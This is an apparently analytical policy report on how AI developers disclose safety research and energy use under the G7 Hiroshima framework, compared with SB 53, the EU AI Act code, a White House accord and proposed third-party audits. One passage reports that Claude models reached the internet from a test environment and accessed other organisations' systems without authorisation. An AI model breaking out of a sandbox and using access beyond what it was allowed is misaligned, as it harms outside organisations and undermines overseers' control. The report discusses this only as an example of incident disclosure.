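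Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by claiming to follow a code of conduct and then breaking one of its commitments. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what consumers buy. The G7 code's promise to prioritise safety research would probably not count as firm and verifiable, because the G7 never specified how much research counts as priority.

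American securities law prohibits materially false statements in connection with trading in a company's securities, wherever the company makes them, so it could cover false statements in a report on the OECD's website. Investors who sue must show, among other things, that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the false statement caused them a loss. Anthropic has more reason to worry about such lawsuits now that the public can buy its shares.

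Vague statements and silence carry much less risk. American courts usually dismiss lawsuits based on general boasts, which they call puffery. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that, under a central part of the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over an omission only if it makes another statement misleading. The safest answer for a company's lawyers is therefore one without figures, such as "We invest in safety research," which is almost impossible to disprove. A specific claim such as "we spent $60 million on safety research in 2025" could be the basis of a lawsuit.

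### Why companies disclose, and what they leave out

Companies also have positive reasons to report. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) found through interviews with reporting organisations that their motives depended on the intended reader. Those writing for the G7 and OECD wanted visibility and international alignment, while those writing for governments and regulators wanted to gain trust and influence future rules. Wanting to influence regulation also gives a company a reason to present its research in the best light.

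Procurement could become a stronger incentive. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large AI users should count a meaningful report in a supplier's favour. But a buyer who only checks that a report exists would give Anthropic's ten-page report the same credit as Microsoft's sixty-page one.

In theory, competition alone could lead every company to disclose, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose four developers devote 8, 6, 3 and 1 per cent of their research computing to safety, and customers assume that a silent company is average. The average is 4.5 per cent, so the first two developers gain by publishing their shares. Customers then assume that the other two average 2 per cent, so the third publishes too, and customers can infer that the fourth has the lowest share.

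It works only if customers care about the figure and can trust it. If the fourth developer can relabel ordinary product work as safety research and report 8 per cent, its figure no longer distinguishes it from the first. Customers can also infer little from a company's silence when it can plausibly cite commercial secrecy. Both problems affect research spending, which may be why so few developers have published the share they spend on safety.

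When the OECD tested the first questionnaire in 2024, participants were already worried about what would happen to sensitive information in their answers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose sending different information to different recipients. Developers would give commercially sensitive details of how they train models only to governments, but would share information on risks and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers. Only developers that contribute information would receive any from their competitors.

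That last rule is a clever incentive because it gives companies something useful in return for being candid. The Hiroshima reports offer no such incentive, since Meta and xAI can read their competitors' reports without filing one. But the public would see less under the proposal. Its categories of information also leave out research budgets, and several of the people who wrote it worked at Google DeepMind, which would have both contributed and received information.

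Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. In cases like Anthropic's, the owners of those systems might have found out and gone public anyway. A company can more easily keep quiet about a cut to its safety research budget, because no one outside the company witnesses it.

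AI companies also helped to write both versions of the questionnaire. According to the OECD's *G7 reporting framework* page, the OECD was "informed by leading AI developers" when it worked on the first version. It makes sense to consult companies, because they know what information they have and which questions are unclear to them.

But a company that helps write a questionnaire can also steer it away from awkward subjects. Neither version includes questions about spending, staff numbers or computing power. No public evidence shows that companies blocked them, and the OECD's wish to attract small firms could explain the omission equally well. The OECD could settle this by publishing each company's comments.

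### What participants say has changed

The direct evidence that Hiroshima reporting affects companies comes from the companies themselves. Participants told the OECD that the process helped them coordinate internally, compare themselves with others, and clarify responsibilities. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites such benefits as a sign that the framework also builds organisations' internal capacity.

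These benefits are plausible. Someone answering the 39 questions has to contact the security, legal and research teams, and may find that two teams each thought the other was handling a risk. But the organisations had volunteered, and they were giving feedback to the body that runs the scheme. The OECD's summary doesn't mention any policy they changed or project they funded as a result. Better coordination may help a firm that is new to managing AI risk much more than it helps Google or Microsoft, which had large teams for this work before the framework existed.

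Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies explain how their governance has changed, whether because of the framework or for other reasons. Even with such explanations, it would be hard to isolate the framework's effect on the companies that reported in both rounds. New laws in California and the EU took effect between the two rounds, and the companies' models became far more capable. Any of these changes could have led a company to expand its safety research.

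### Evidence from climate reporting

Researchers have much better evidence on climate disclosure. In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but not to cut them. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the affected companies with listed companies elsewhere in Europe, before and after the change. If emissions had fallen by 10 per cent at British firms and 2 per cent at the others, for example, the law's estimated effect would be the 8-point difference.

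They found that the affected firms cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Emissions also fell by about 10 per cent relative to sales, so the firms had not simply shrunk. The data are unusually good because they cover individual power stations, steel mills and other plants over ten years, and come from the EU's emissions trading system, which requires independent verification.

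The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same law and estimated a reduction of about 16 per cent, using outside estimates and figures that companies had volunteered. An earlier draft of the study by Downar and colleagues found a reduction of 14 to 18 per cent. The published version can't rule out that some firms moved emissions to plants outside Europe, or that other reporting duties in the same law contributed.

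The British case is especially relevant to the Hiroshima reports because much of the information was already available. A public register listed each plant's emissions, and more than two-thirds of the affected firms already took part in the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme. Downar and colleagues suggest that the law worked by putting one total for each company where investors, customers and employees could easily find it. If they are right, the law added pressure that voluntary disclosure had not created.

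Other research on voluntary disclosure is more discouraging. In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (2011), Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon studied American electric utilities that could choose which emissions reductions to report to a voluntary government register. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose, and emissions fell at the utilities that didn't participate. Participation had no significant effect on how much carbon a utility emitted per unit of electricity. The Hiroshima framework's questions about research allow similar selection, since a company can describe projects it started and omit one it closed.

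Even a mandatory question about safety spending might not produce the British result. Safety research has no agreed unit, so a company under pressure could raise its figure by reclassifying work it already does. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company, and the firms in the study couldn't lower their verified emissions by relabelling them. Downar and colleagues describe greenhouse gases as a relative exception among the things companies report, because most of the others lack an accepted measure that a third party can verify.

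The comparison works much better for AI's environmental effects. Meters record a developer's yearly electricity use in standard units, and an auditor can check the total against bills. If governments required every large developer to publish that total in the same place each year, the British evidence suggests that some would use less electricity than they otherwise would. An 8 per cent effect would still be small compared with the 24 per cent rise in Microsoft's electricity use in one year.

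### Laws and agreements with stronger checks

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require companies to have an outside audit or to disclose their spending on safety research or their electricity use.

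SB 53 could still apply to claims in a Hiroshima report about research on preventing catastrophic risks, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's management of those risks, even in documents the law does not require. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects employees who report violations, which matters because the public learned from insiders that OpenAI had fallen short of its 20 per cent computing pledge. The protection would be weaker for someone who reveals a cut to research on fairness or privacy, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover those subjects.

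The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, who can sign a code of practice to show that they meet those duties. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models and, in most cases, have independent outsiders evaluate it. They also agree to have senior management oversee whether those responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, money and computing power. Of the four arrangements compared here with the Hiroshima framework, the code comes closest to covering investment in safety. But it doesn't set an amount or require companies to publish one, and it covers only resources for managing a company's own risks, so a grant to a university wouldn't count.

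The AI Act also requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give this information to the AI Office on request. The code's standard form has fields for the electricity used in training and the amount of computation used to answer prompts on a benchmark, but not for the electricity used to answer prompts. The EU can fine companies for supplying incorrect information, so these figures should be more reliable than a voluntary statement, but the public can't see them.

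The newest arrangement is the White House accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. They committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". None of the reported terms covers research spending or the environment.

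In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, and no reported term requires anyone to publish their findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the deal as "police yourselves". Three of the signatories, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), have never filed a Hiroshima report, while Microsoft and Amazon have both filed one but did not sign the accord.

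| | Binding | Who checks | Research and investment | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | No | Nobody checks the substance | Yes, without amounts | Yes, without amounts |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Attorney general | No | No |
| EU code, safety chapter | Optional way to meet binding duties | AI Office and outside evaluators | Only resources for managing systemic risk | No |
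| EU AI Act, model documentation | Yes | AI Office, on request | No | Yes, but not public |
| White House accord | No | Auditor hired by the company | No | No |

The arrangements with stronger checks therefore mostly leave out research and investment, while the Hiroshima framework covers them but does not check what companies report. This makes some sense, because legislators want companies to control specific dangers and may not care how much they spend doing so. But research that a company shares or funds elsewhere can also protect people from other developers' models, and none of these laws gives companies a reason to share or fund more of it.

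### Audit notes and third-party reviews

Bogen and colleagues propose a modest addition to the Hiroshima framework. Each company would state whether an outsider had audited any part of its report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then give more weight to the audited answers.

Some companies could fill in such a note today. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the company's ISO 42001 certification, which requires an outside audit, covers Foundry, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot. But that audit doesn't confirm anything the company reports about research grants. A note at the top of a report could make unaudited answers seem more credible, so the OECD would need to attach each note to a particular answer.

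*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety policy, and distinguishes this from reviewing whether the policy is good enough. The same distinction applies to research. An auditor could confirm that a company used 6 per cent of its research computing for work it classes as safety, without judging whether 6 per cent is enough or whether the research is good.

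Three levels of review have been proposed. In the simplest, one of the four largest accounting firms reads documents such as published policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. This would be cheap but almost useless to the public, who wouldn't learn the result. In the second, an accounting firm works with a specialist in testing AI models to read internal reports and interview staff every twelve months, and the company publishes the overall result. The most thorough review adds access to technical systems and a published summary of the findings.

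The middle version would suit the Hiroshima framework best, since companies are already supposed to report annually. Some examples from companies' disclosures show that its value would depend on the type of claim.

| Claim | Records an auditor could use | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to the AI Safety Fund | Payment records | Almost nothing |
| 38 grants under a computing programme | Account records and confirmation from recipients | Which grants support safety research |
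| More than 300 papers on responsible AI | A list of titles and dates | Which papers belong on the list |
| 6 per cent of research computing used for safety | Logs of computing jobs | How to classify projects with two purposes |
| "We prioritise safety research" | None that would settle it | What "prioritise" means |

An auditor can quickly check the first claim but has no useful way to check the last. Most first-round answers about research resemble the last claim, so requiring audits without first asking for figures would achieve little.

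Reviews also create a security risk, because a reviewer who sees how a developer protects its models could leak information valuable to attackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can limit this risk by restricting what reviewers see and recording which files they open. The risk is smaller still when reviewers check claims about research spending, since an auditor needs payment records and job logs rather than the models themselves.

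Fees and staff time are a bigger obstacle for small firms. Even a basic audit would take many times longer than filling in the form, and a consultancy with fewer than ten employees would probably stop reporting if it had to be audited. The OECD could avoid this by asking only large model developers for audits, or by keeping audits optional and clearly marking which answers had been audited.

Independence is harder to secure, because a company that chooses and pays its reviewer can choose a more lenient one next time. Naming the reviewer and publishing its findings would help, since a reviewer that approved a false figure would risk its reputation. The OECD could also list approved reviewers and assign one to each company.

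Companies already buy a cheaper kind of check, called limited assurance, for their emissions figures. The auditor does enough work to state that it found nothing to suggest the figures are wrong, which is a weaker statement than the one it makes about the company's accounts. Limited assurance would be a reasonable first step for research figures. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all filed Hiroshima reports and agreed under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor. They could ask those auditors to check a few research figures at the same time, for little extra cost, and publish the results in their next reports.
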